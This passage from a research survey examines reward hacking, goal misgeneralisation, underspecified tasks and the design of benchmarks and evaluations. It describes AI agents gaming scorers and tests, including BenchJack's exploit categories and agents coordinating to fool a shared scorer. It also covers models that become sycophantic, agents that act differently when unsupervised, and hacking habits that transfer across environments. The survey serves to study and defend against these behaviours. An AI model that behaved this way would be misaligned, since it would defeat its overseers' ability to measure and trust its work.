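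This is not yet reward hacking, because an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing. It becomes reward hacking when a trained reward model scores the wrong thing. If a developer trains a reward model on pictures of successfully finished levels, all with the coin at the end, the model may give points for reaching the wall. An agent that learns from this reward model after release will get better at reaching the wall, and nothing in its score will correct it.

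People's choices can be just as ambiguous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

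Confusing the two can do a lot of damage. Suppose a day at home is worth 0 to Alice, a day at the airport −1 and a day's holiday 20, and that she spends about 100 days at home between trips. Travelling is then worth (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 a day. A reward model learned from her repeated trips to airports might give each airport day +1. Under that model, travelling earns (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 a day, while staying at the airport earns 1 a day. The best policy under the learned reward therefore leaves Alice at the airport for good, which is worth −1 a day to her, the worst possible result.

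Marklund and colleagues prove that in a three-state example with this structure, even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst result if the end is valuable enough and occurs rarely enough. They also show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this confusion. If people choose between single steps according to what they expect to follow, the method learns the expected future value of each situation instead of its reward, even with unlimited data, so collecting more choices of the same kind after release would not help. The first proof covers only the small example, but they expect the problem wherever people can linger over a means but rarely reach the end.

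### Asking people about the disputed cases

The simplest remedy is to vary the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But this remedy only works if the designer thinks to vary the coin's position.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed DivDis, a method that looks for the ambiguity automatically. The paper's running example is a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A program that recognises only the background would label them all correctly. Similarly, many real X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a program can learn to spot the drain and then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

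DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head learns to classify the labeled photographs correctly. Training also uses new, unlabeled photographs, some showing cows on sand, and pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on them. One head may then learn to classify the animal and the other the background. Independence works better than simple disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another head would still use the same features.

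The method then finds the new photographs on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert may be enough to choose between the heads. In tests where the misleading feature always accompanied the right answer, DivDis with four labels beat two other methods with 128. The approach seems well suited to a deployed system, because users supply new unlabelled cases every day and people would have to look only at the disputed ones.

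Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on riggable rewards, uses the term *concept extrapolation* for safely extending what a system has learned to new situations. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer, suggests it could help with Goodhart's law and with systems that tamper with their own reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested it on the coin problem. Their agent first learned which situations earned reward on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had moved, without reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the wall and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a high-scoring picture for each function and choose the right function, and the agent then trained on it.

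| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| "Prudent" agent, no human answer | 65.4% |
| Agent given one human answer | 71.7% |

The prudent agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards, so it tried to both get the coin and reach the wall. This caution is sensible when both goals are achievable and give similar rewards. If one candidate gave rewards ten times as large as the other's, maximising the average would be nearly the same as pursuing that one alone.

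Armstrong and colleagues hoped their algorithm, ACE, could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation. Later results have been more modest. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that DivDis works best when the misleading feature matches the right answer in half of the unlabelled cases. At other proportions, the accuracy of DivDis and a similar method fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best combination of network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. In a deployed system, the proportion depends on what users do, so developers can't set it to suit the method.

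*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. ACE makes the heads disagree only on the cases where they already disagree most. It takes a minimum for how often the two concepts differ instead of assuming a particular mixture, but it still works poorly if that minimum is set too high.

Of the tests by Daniels and colleagues, the one on tampered measurements is closest to reward hacking. In the trusted data, the sensors report a good outcome exactly when the outcome is good. In the untrusted data, an agent may have interfered with the sensors, so a predictor has to tell real successes from faked ones. ACE did better than DivDis, but an existing method that looks for evidence of tampering did best. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case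 a person can choose only between heads that have both learned the wrong thing.

### Tasks that leave something out

Underspecified tasks are appealing because they give a system no checklist to work through, so it has to infer what the person wants or ask. The BASALT competition, which began in 2021, was an early example of tasks without a reward function. Its tasks, set in the video game Minecraft, included making a beautiful waterfall and building a house in the style of the local village. Entrants received written descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people playing, and human judges compared videos of the resulting agents. Human judges can recognize whether an agent has built a house, but they are too slow to score every action of a system that keeps learning. If developers train a reward model to imitate the judges, the system again has a proxy to exploit.

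Scoring a model on criteria withheld from training can also expose hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained against an explicit rubric for medical consultations. Its score rose on the rubric's criteria but fell on physicians' criteria not used in training. The same judge applied both sets, so the difference came from the criteria. In answer to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

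Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied missing instructions. They took long tasks in office work, programming and the use of software tools from three existing benchmarks and removed information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. A language model first rated each piece of information from 0 to 1 for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces with the highest values of

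*criticality* × (1 − *guessability*)

were the first candidates for removal. Agents then tried the shortened tasks several times, to show whether the missing piece really mattered. This also helped to weed out deletions that produced a different but complete task. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", for instance, becomes a perfectly clear request for all users if the ages go.

The final benchmark has 285 underspecified tasks. Agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions but answered only questions about the missing parts. The table shows how often agents asked questions and the share of tasks they solved at least once in three attempts.

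| Model | Tool use: attempts with a question | Solved without / with a user to ask | Programming: attempts with a question | Solved without / with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% / 74% | 81% | 69% / 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% / 71% | 11% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% / 72% | 12% | 69% / 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% / 65% | 0% | 73% / 72% |

A second breakdown in the same paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's gain on the tool-use tasks as 31 points, not 26. On the office tasks, every model gained between four and about seven points, even though GPT-5.2 asked a question in 87 percent of its attempts. The models are about a year old, so the table is a better guide to how such a test works than to how current agents behave.

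Asking more questions was not always better. Of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, a judge model flagged 38 percent for asking too much. Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. When told the user was waiting, it asked 266 questions and its partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points. When told the user was busy, it asked 124 questions and the score still rose by 16.7 points, about two thirds as much.

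*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and scored finishing a task separately from keeping to its rules. It included six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted the complete and incomplete versions in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for a total of 20,160 runs.

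| What was unclear | Asked | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
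| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the answer would have supplied all the missing information.

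Agents asked questions most often when they didn't know what to produce. They seldom asked when they could finish the job but might be breaking a rule, which is the more worrying case for reward hacking. Still, an agent that breaks a rule it was never told about isn't necessarily hacking. In one task, agents read a file of account credentials only when the instructions left out the restrictions. A careful person might have left the file alone, but the score doesn't show whether the agents used poor judgement or just didn't know the rule.

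The harness greatly affected how often a model asked questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47 percent of its incomplete tasks in one harness and in 3 percent in another. Measuring how readily a model asks may therefore tell a developer little about how readily a product built on it will ask. Performance on complete tasks also did not reliably predict performance on incomplete ones, since the two GPT models led on complete tasks but came last on incomplete ones.

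*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied agents maintaining computer systems, where a wrong guess can do serious damage. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions didn't make the target clear. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on what they did.

### Would training on incomplete tasks reduce hacking?

LHAW and AM-Bench test how well agents infer or ask for what is missing from their instructions. Both score the results against the complete instructions, which the agent doesn't see, and neither trains an agent. If developers trained agents on these scores, the reward would be static, and the Cooper experiment showed that a policy can learn to exploit a static reward without reading it.

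Suppose 80 percent of users who don't name a file format want a spreadsheet. The right file earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and asking about the format subtracts 0.3. Guessing "spreadsheet" earns 0.8 on average, while asking earns 0.7, so training teaches the policy to guess, and one in five of these users gets the wrong file. If the penalty for asking is 0.1 instead, asking earns 0.9 and the policy learns to ask every time. Whether the policy seems interested in what users want therefore depends on the penalty the developer chose.

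If developers reward an agent for asking questions, the agent can exploit the reward by asking unhelpful ones. *InfoPO* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent when a user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long reply that changes the agent's plans without supplying the missing order number. The paper calls this *open-question reward hacking* and checks for it by comparing such questions with requests for specific details. Composer's needless clarifying questions show that an agent can also score better by asking a question just to postpone a risky edit.

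Training can also lead agents to ask too many or too few questions without a deliberate exploit. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), agents had to work out which object a speaker meant. One method that asked questions was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for a system that never asked. After deductions for its questions, the asking method's average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for the other system. In one training run with GRPO, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that called for two or three.

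A fair test therefore needs complete tasks as well as incomplete ones. An agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on the incomplete tasks and fail every complete one. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its method asked about 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84 percent of all instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates could differ a good deal in how well they judged when to ask.

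Tasks with incomplete instructions are also harder to grade. *TestJack* (2026), on auditing coding benchmarks, points out that benchmark authors often omit requirements they expect any reader to infer. If an agent fails a test of such a requirement, the instructions may be at fault. Alternatively, the agent may have understood the requirement but skipped it, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests don't check. That would be a mild form of reward hacking, but the failed test looks the same in both cases. ImpossibleBench avoids the problem by stating the requirement in full.

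One way to distinguish hacking from a failure caused by unclear instructions is to test separately what the agent has understood. *SWE-Clar* (2026) lets a coding agent question a simulated client before it writes any software. Acceptance tests then score the software, and the agent gets a separate score for answering questions about the client's requirements. If the agent states a requirement correctly but leaves it out of the program, unclear instructions don't explain the omission.

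When the grading criteria are also incomplete, a judge has to fill the gaps. For example, a rubric may reward both safety and brevity without saying which matters more. The verdict can then depend on whose view the judge adopts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that verdicts based on a person's own marks for each criterion went against that person's preference in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons, while verdicts based on the average of other people's marks did so in 28.8 percent. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that the best model judge matched people about as well as people matched each other on the quality of a task, but not on more subjective criteria. Leaving out criteria therefore gives more influence to the judge's own preferences, which a policy can learn to exploit.

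A direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. One group would get complete instructions, and another would get instructions with pieces missing and a user it could ask questions. Removing pieces of the instructions also makes the tasks more varied, which might reduce hacking by itself, so a third group should get complete instructions in many different wordings.

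After long training, the researchers would compare how often each group hacked on unfamiliar tasks. ImpossibleBench could supply some of these. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a broader set. In one of its tasks, the model works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Gaming is measured by how much more often the model leaves out the link for a hostile customer than for a friendly one. A drop in hacking would count as evidence only if the model still did as well on ordinary tasks, since a weaker model may hack less because it can do less. The researchers would need about 430 test tasks per group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a hacking rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent. They would also need several training runs in case one was unusual.

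A search found no published experiment of this kind. The closest is *Rubric Dropout*, which *RubricArmor* describes as leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. This doesn't lower the average reward for an exploit. If a rubric has ten equal criteria and each step uses five, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a fifth of the marks half the time, which averages to a tenth, the same as under the full rubric. The reward becomes less predictable, but the policy still gets the same instructions, so the method doesn't test whether having to infer or ask what someone wants makes a system less likely to cheat.

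## Varied benchmarks, and benchmarks renewed over time

*Task diversity* is variation among training or test tasks that stops one exploit from working on all of them. It may discourage hacking even when every instruction is complete.

Suppose a system meets 100 kinds of task equally often. Honest work earns 0.7 on each, while an exploit earns 1 where it works and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average reward for three ways of behaving.

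| Kinds of task on which the exploit works | Always honest | Always exploits | Exploits only where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.703 |
| 50 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 in 100 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the exploit works on only one kind of task, a system that uses it everywhere earns almost nothing. A system that recognises the vulnerable task and uses the exploit only there earns just 0.003 more than an honest one. In the earlier example, where the advantage was 0.3, the exploit took over at the 24th update. With a hundredth of that advantage, the same growth rule means it would take over after about 2,300 updates, or almost 16 months at one update every five hours. If every kind of task had its own flaw, hacking could earn as much reward as in the bottom row, but the system would have to find 100 different exploits.

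Varying the tasks does not protect against a flaw in a grader that they all share. An exploit that fools the grader earns reward on every task, and adding another 900 kinds of task with the same grader does not change that.

### Flaws that a whole benchmark shares

Benchmarks often share flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated auditor called BenchJack and applies it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, with about 8,600 tasks in programming, web browsing, desktop work and other areas. BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for flaws, and write an exploit, which must earn a high score through the benchmark's normal procedure without solving any tasks.

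BenchJack reported 219 flaws of eight types. Some benchmarks don't properly separate the agent from the program that scores it, leave the answers within the agent's reach, or give the agent more permissions than it needs. Some scoring programs run code the agent supplies or rely on output the agent can alter. Others match text too loosely or have gaps in their logic. A language model acting as judge may follow instructions hidden in an answer.

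Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in one task barely changes the total score, while poor separation between agent and scorer can expose all the tasks. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are unusually varied. The exploit there worked on every task in one part of the benchmark but on fewer than 90 percent overall. This is slight evidence in favour of variety, though it comes from only one benchmark.

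Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share from near 100 percent to under 10 percent, and on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it reached zero within three rounds.

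SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that stayed open to attack, because patching the code can't fix basic design flaws such as running the agent and the scorer in the same place. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. A different auditor, or a policy with months to search, might find one.

A shared scorer can also give agents with different tasks a common interest. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing answers. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so hundreds of agents worked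 together on ways to fool the scorer that all of them could use. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that in their own reasoning, the agents most often cited learning about the scorer as their motive for joining the attack.

Different training environments can share a flaw too. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned reward by recovering finished solutions they could access. The habit of looking for leftover solutions worked in two training environments and on two benchmarks, even though their tasks seemed different.

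New environments also introduce new flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing environments before training and checking them again as the system became more capable, with 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during a single training run. Some publicly available environments revealed their answers, and others included tasks with no problem statement. If one environment in ten exposes its answers, a system that trains on 100 of them will meet about ten where searching for the answer is rewarded.

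### What training on varied environments teaches

A system that encounters many flawed environments could learn either many separate tricks or a general habit of looking for them. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts the general habit.

The closest experiment is in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which trained a model to exploit rewards in up to three areas: flattering users, writing needlessly long answers and gaming coding tests. Training on coding exploits alone raised the rate of flattery from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded flattery. Training on flattery alone raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Training on all three had stronger effects than training on any one.

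Variety also helped the defence, which uses an auditor, a model trained to detect hacking. Training the defence on flattery alone cut the rate of gaming on coding tests from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while training it on all three areas cut the rate to 21.4 percent. Variety seems to have strengthened whatever the training taught. But each added area also brought a new exploit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied tasks from that of more practice at hacking.

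Liu and colleagues' results with simulated regulations also suggest that skill at finding loopholes transfers. A model trained only on versions of real regulations found more loopholes in invented rules it had not seen than models trained directly on those rules. The lead was more than 15 percentage points, measured using the best of several saved versions of the model. Real regulations may be better practice because they contain several loopholes that interact.

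A few examples of hacking in the training data can be enough for a model to learn to hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 sample answers, fewer than 200 of which (1.2 percent) contained a hack. Every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Llama 3.1 learned to hack during the reinforcement learning that followed. The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

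This result doesn't contradict the calculation for one task in a hundred, where the exploit was rare because it was seldom rewarded. In *Countdown-Code*, the exploit was rare in the sample answers, but the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded it repeatedly.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for such habits by giving leading models new programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The leaks in *Maco-RL* and *Avalon-M1* make this plausible, but Gui tested only models that were already trained, so the cause remains an inference.

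Other recent results show that such habits are not inevitable. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with a hacking test that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the same pattern.

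The gap between companies suggests that training makes a large difference, but it doesn't show which part of training is responsible. Task difficulty also matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, most models hacked more as tasks got harder, which fits Gui's finding. So a test that covers many subjects can still miss hacking if most of its tasks are easy.

The evidence on variety itself is thin. None of these studies increased the number of environments while holding the exploits and the amount of training constant. Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew what to vary. It is an open question whether variety helps when nobody has identified the flaw.

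### A second score that the agent cannot see

Varied tasks reduce what an agent gains by hacking, but they don't reveal when it happens. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games published in 2017, reveals hacking by scoring the agent twice, with a reward it sees and a hidden measure of whether it did what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the nine games into text for language models. The instructions list the possible moves but don't explain the goal, the reward or what counts as safe.

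In the game Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square. The visible reward deducts points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden measure always deducts them. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden measure. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or make them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden measure.

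Since the models had to guess the goal, some of this could be because they misunderstood it. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps but earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. Telling one Qwen3 model to complete laps removed much of the failure, but not all of it, raising the model's hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length scored 48.4 without being told.

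They also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. A gap between visible and hidden scores appeared only after training. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile, much as the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while the hidden measure ended near zero out of a possible 50 or so. The models were competent enough to find the nearby reward at once, and they never tried a full lap afterwards. In Absent Supervisor, instructions to explore delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

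The hidden measure shows what an agent did but not why. In a game that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, the reasoning version of Qwen3 earned a near-perfect hidden score because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect. Small changes to the game, like those researchers made to Atari games, might have exposed the mistake.

The second score also has to stay out of training. If developers add it to the reward, it becomes another proxy, and they need a new hidden measure to check it. That measure takes only a few lines of code in a grid game, but for a deployed assistant it might be a monthly review by experts, which would cost far more and cover far fewer cases.

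### Renewing the tasks

Even a varied benchmark can be predictable, and a developer who knows its tasks has an incentive to train for those and neglect the rest. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a developer who wants a high published score and an evaluator who wants models to be good at everything that matters to society.

The paper assumes a finite set of possible tasks, each weighted by its importance to society. Neither the evaluator nor the developer knows all the tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces a scoring rule and a way of choosing tasks. The developer then picks the model with the highest expected score, given its beliefs about what the test will contain.

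Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome if it leaves anything out. Suppose three skills matter equally, and a developer can give a model any skill levels whose squares add up to 1. If the published test covers only two of the skills, the developer sets those at 0.71 each and the third at 0, for an average of 0.47 across all three, compared with 0.58 for a model equally good at each.

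The evaluator can get the balanced model without owning a test of the third skill. It has to keep its tasks secret and draw one at random, and the developer has to believe that all three skills are equally likely to come up. In general, the loss to society is at most

4*B* × *distance between the developer's beliefs and the true weights*,

where *B* is the most that a task's score can vary between models, and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight. Secrecy helps only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer who correctly guessed that there was no test of the third skill would ignore it again.

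One random task gives a very noisy score. Averaging *k* tasks reduces the variance roughly in proportion to *k*, but publishing them tells the developer more about what the evaluator tends to ask. After *t* rounds, with *N* possible tasks, the limit on the loss has grown to

4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*).

With 400 possible tasks, this limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds if the evaluator reveals four tasks per round, and after 13 rounds if it reveals 32. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leakage but makes the scores noisier.

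The solution is to keep correcting the test. In each round, the evaluator finds a neglected area, perhaps from users' complaints or an audit, and shifts a share *ρ* of the test's weight to it. Each round multiplies the effect of the original bias by 1 − *ρ*, so at 10 percent a round, less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. Finding gaps is itself random and adds some error, which becomes negligible only when the corrections are very small or very broad, so the model recovers alignment only in the limit.

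Faster correction allows more openness, because what the developer has learned goes out of date sooner. If *σ* is the standard deviation of scores across tasks, the number of tasks to reveal that best balances noise against leakage is

*k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*),

provided *ρN* is larger than *σ*². With 400 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best whole number is three tasks a round at a correction rate of 10 percent and five at 20 percent. The formula gives variance and misalignment equal importance, which is a choice and not a result.

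Truong and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions. They then simulated an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills and had 90 suitable tasks out of a pool of 400. The developer divided a fixed capacity among all eight skills.

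When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer did poorly on the full set, no matter how many tasks there were. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, the developer came close to the best possible result if it knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks. Over 200 rounds without correction, misalignment kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more. With correction, it rose and then fell. Revealing many tasks and updating them rarely was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default.

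MMLU-Pro supplied only the structure of the tasks, and no company changed its training in response to anything. The theory also depends on the developer's beliefs, which are hard to measure. In practice, adding tasks is slow. HELM, a well-known benchmark suite, added about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

The model's most important assumption for reward hacking is that the score on each task accurately measures ability. The model covers a developer who neglects what the test leaves out, but not a policy that fools the grader. An evaluator could draw new tasks every week and still grade them all with the same flawed scorer. A benchmark therefore needs both BenchJack's repairs and the replacement of tasks, because they solve different problems.

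The model also describes companies that see a few scores each round, but a policy that learns from its own reward may be trained on thousands of scored tasks in a single update. With a pool of 400, secrecy would stop helping almost at once, so developers would have to keep the renewed test separate from the reward.

### Testing systems that go on changing

Renewing the test isn't enough if the system keeps learning afterward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, users sometimes object to a refusal, and most who object have a legitimate purpose. An assistant that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it.

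If a system also learns from its safety tests, testing it more often may teach it to pass the tests rather than to be safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this by switching learning off during each test. They also think it is impossible to test every version of a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user, so they propose studying whole courses of behaviour, which they call trajectories, before release.

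An evaluator would run many copies of a system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some copies would follow a script, some would interact with simulated users who respond to their actions, and some would choose their own next task. All would learn from feedback as they would in real use. At regular intervals, the evaluator would pause learning to measure what each copy can do and tends to do before resuming it.

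The results would show which states the system can end up in and how often it reaches them. Developers could also use the results to train a monitor that predicts, from a system's current state and its next few interactions, how its behaviour will change. They could then pause or undo learning before the behaviour became harmful.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two obstacles to prediction. Tiny differences in experience might grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and sandbox tests might reveal only some of them. One example can prove that either problem exists, but no number of well-behaved trajectories can rule it out. They recommend designing systems to be more predictable, for instance by limiting how much experience a system can accumulate.

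A sandbox could catch hacking that develops slowly, which a single test before release can't do. It would still miss rare cases. Suppose one trajectory in a thousand leads to a habit of hacking. A sandbox with 100 trajectories would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one, while a product whose model learns separately from each of a million users would have about a thousand.

The sandbox also has to reproduce the real reward, including its flaws. A sandbox with accurate simulated programmers but a different rule for discarding sessions would never have led Composer to break its tool calls. And if the system has already learned to exploit a flaw in the tests, it can still do so with learning switched off, and the map would then show hacking as an improvement in ability. This is still a proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call for trials on today's systems to find out how serious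 the obstacles are.

### What a memory score leaves out

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that learn through context and memory. It covers six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In each, a system works through a series of related problems with something to discover along the way. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and it earns more reward for using fewer queries. The database changes halfway through, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

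A strong model might do well without learning anything. The benchmark therefore runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The *gain* is the reward with memory minus the reward without it. To compare tasks, Asawa and colleagues normalise the gain by dividing it by the most the system could have gained. If a system's reward is 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent.

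The best result was 25.4 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2 percent. Other dedicated memory systems mostly did no better than the plain history, and they sometimes hurt performance by retaining early mistakes or outdated facts.

Gain can be used to distinguish real learning from ability the model already had, but not useful learning from hacking. In the example below, an honest system learns to solve more problems. A second system solves half the problems honestly, but without memory it also finds an exploit by chance in one problem out of ten. With memory, it uses the exploit every time.

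| System | Reward without memory | Reward with memory | Normalised gain | Change in real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the task | 0.50 | 0.70 | 40% | +0.20 |
| Remembers an exploit | 0.55 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.45 |

The hacking system gets a perfect score for learning while its real success falls from 0.45 to zero. This is a realistic worry because models reliably reused the planted loophole in the Wordle experiment. Evaluators could apply the remedy from the grid games by computing the gain twice, once on the reward and once on a hidden measure. A large difference between the two would suggest hacking.

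Even a genuine gain can be hard to explain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system with memory may also have a longer conversation history or files left over from earlier work, and either could produce the gain. It recommends comparing the system with versions that have no memory, the full history, a fixed store of information or the same amount of computation. These comparisons would not detect an exploit, but they could show where the system stores it, which someone would need to know to delete it.

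Continual Learning Bench also includes no systems that change their weights. Its series are only tens of problems long, so an exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear.

### Comparing scores from different dates

Renewing a benchmark makes it harder to measure progress. Suppose a model scores 60 in January and its successor scores 65 in June on a new set of tasks. The successor may be better, or the tasks may be easier. If the evaluator runs the January model on the June tasks and it scores 50, the improvement on those tasks is 15 points. For a system that learns in use, the evaluator can make this comparison only if someone saved its weights and memory in January.

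An alternative is to keep some secret tasks the same across versions, but those become less informative as developers learn about them. A fixed reference model makes systems comparable on one set of tasks, but evaluators have to run it again when the tasks change. Asawa and colleagues measure rewards against GPT-5.4 without memory, so a system's score doesn't change when others are added to the list. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) similarly measures the gain of every learning method against the same five runs without memory.

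Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts hacking. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates of how long a task the model could handle, measured in human working time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with suspected cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. If an evaluator changed this rule between tests, the same model could appear to have improved more than twentyfold.
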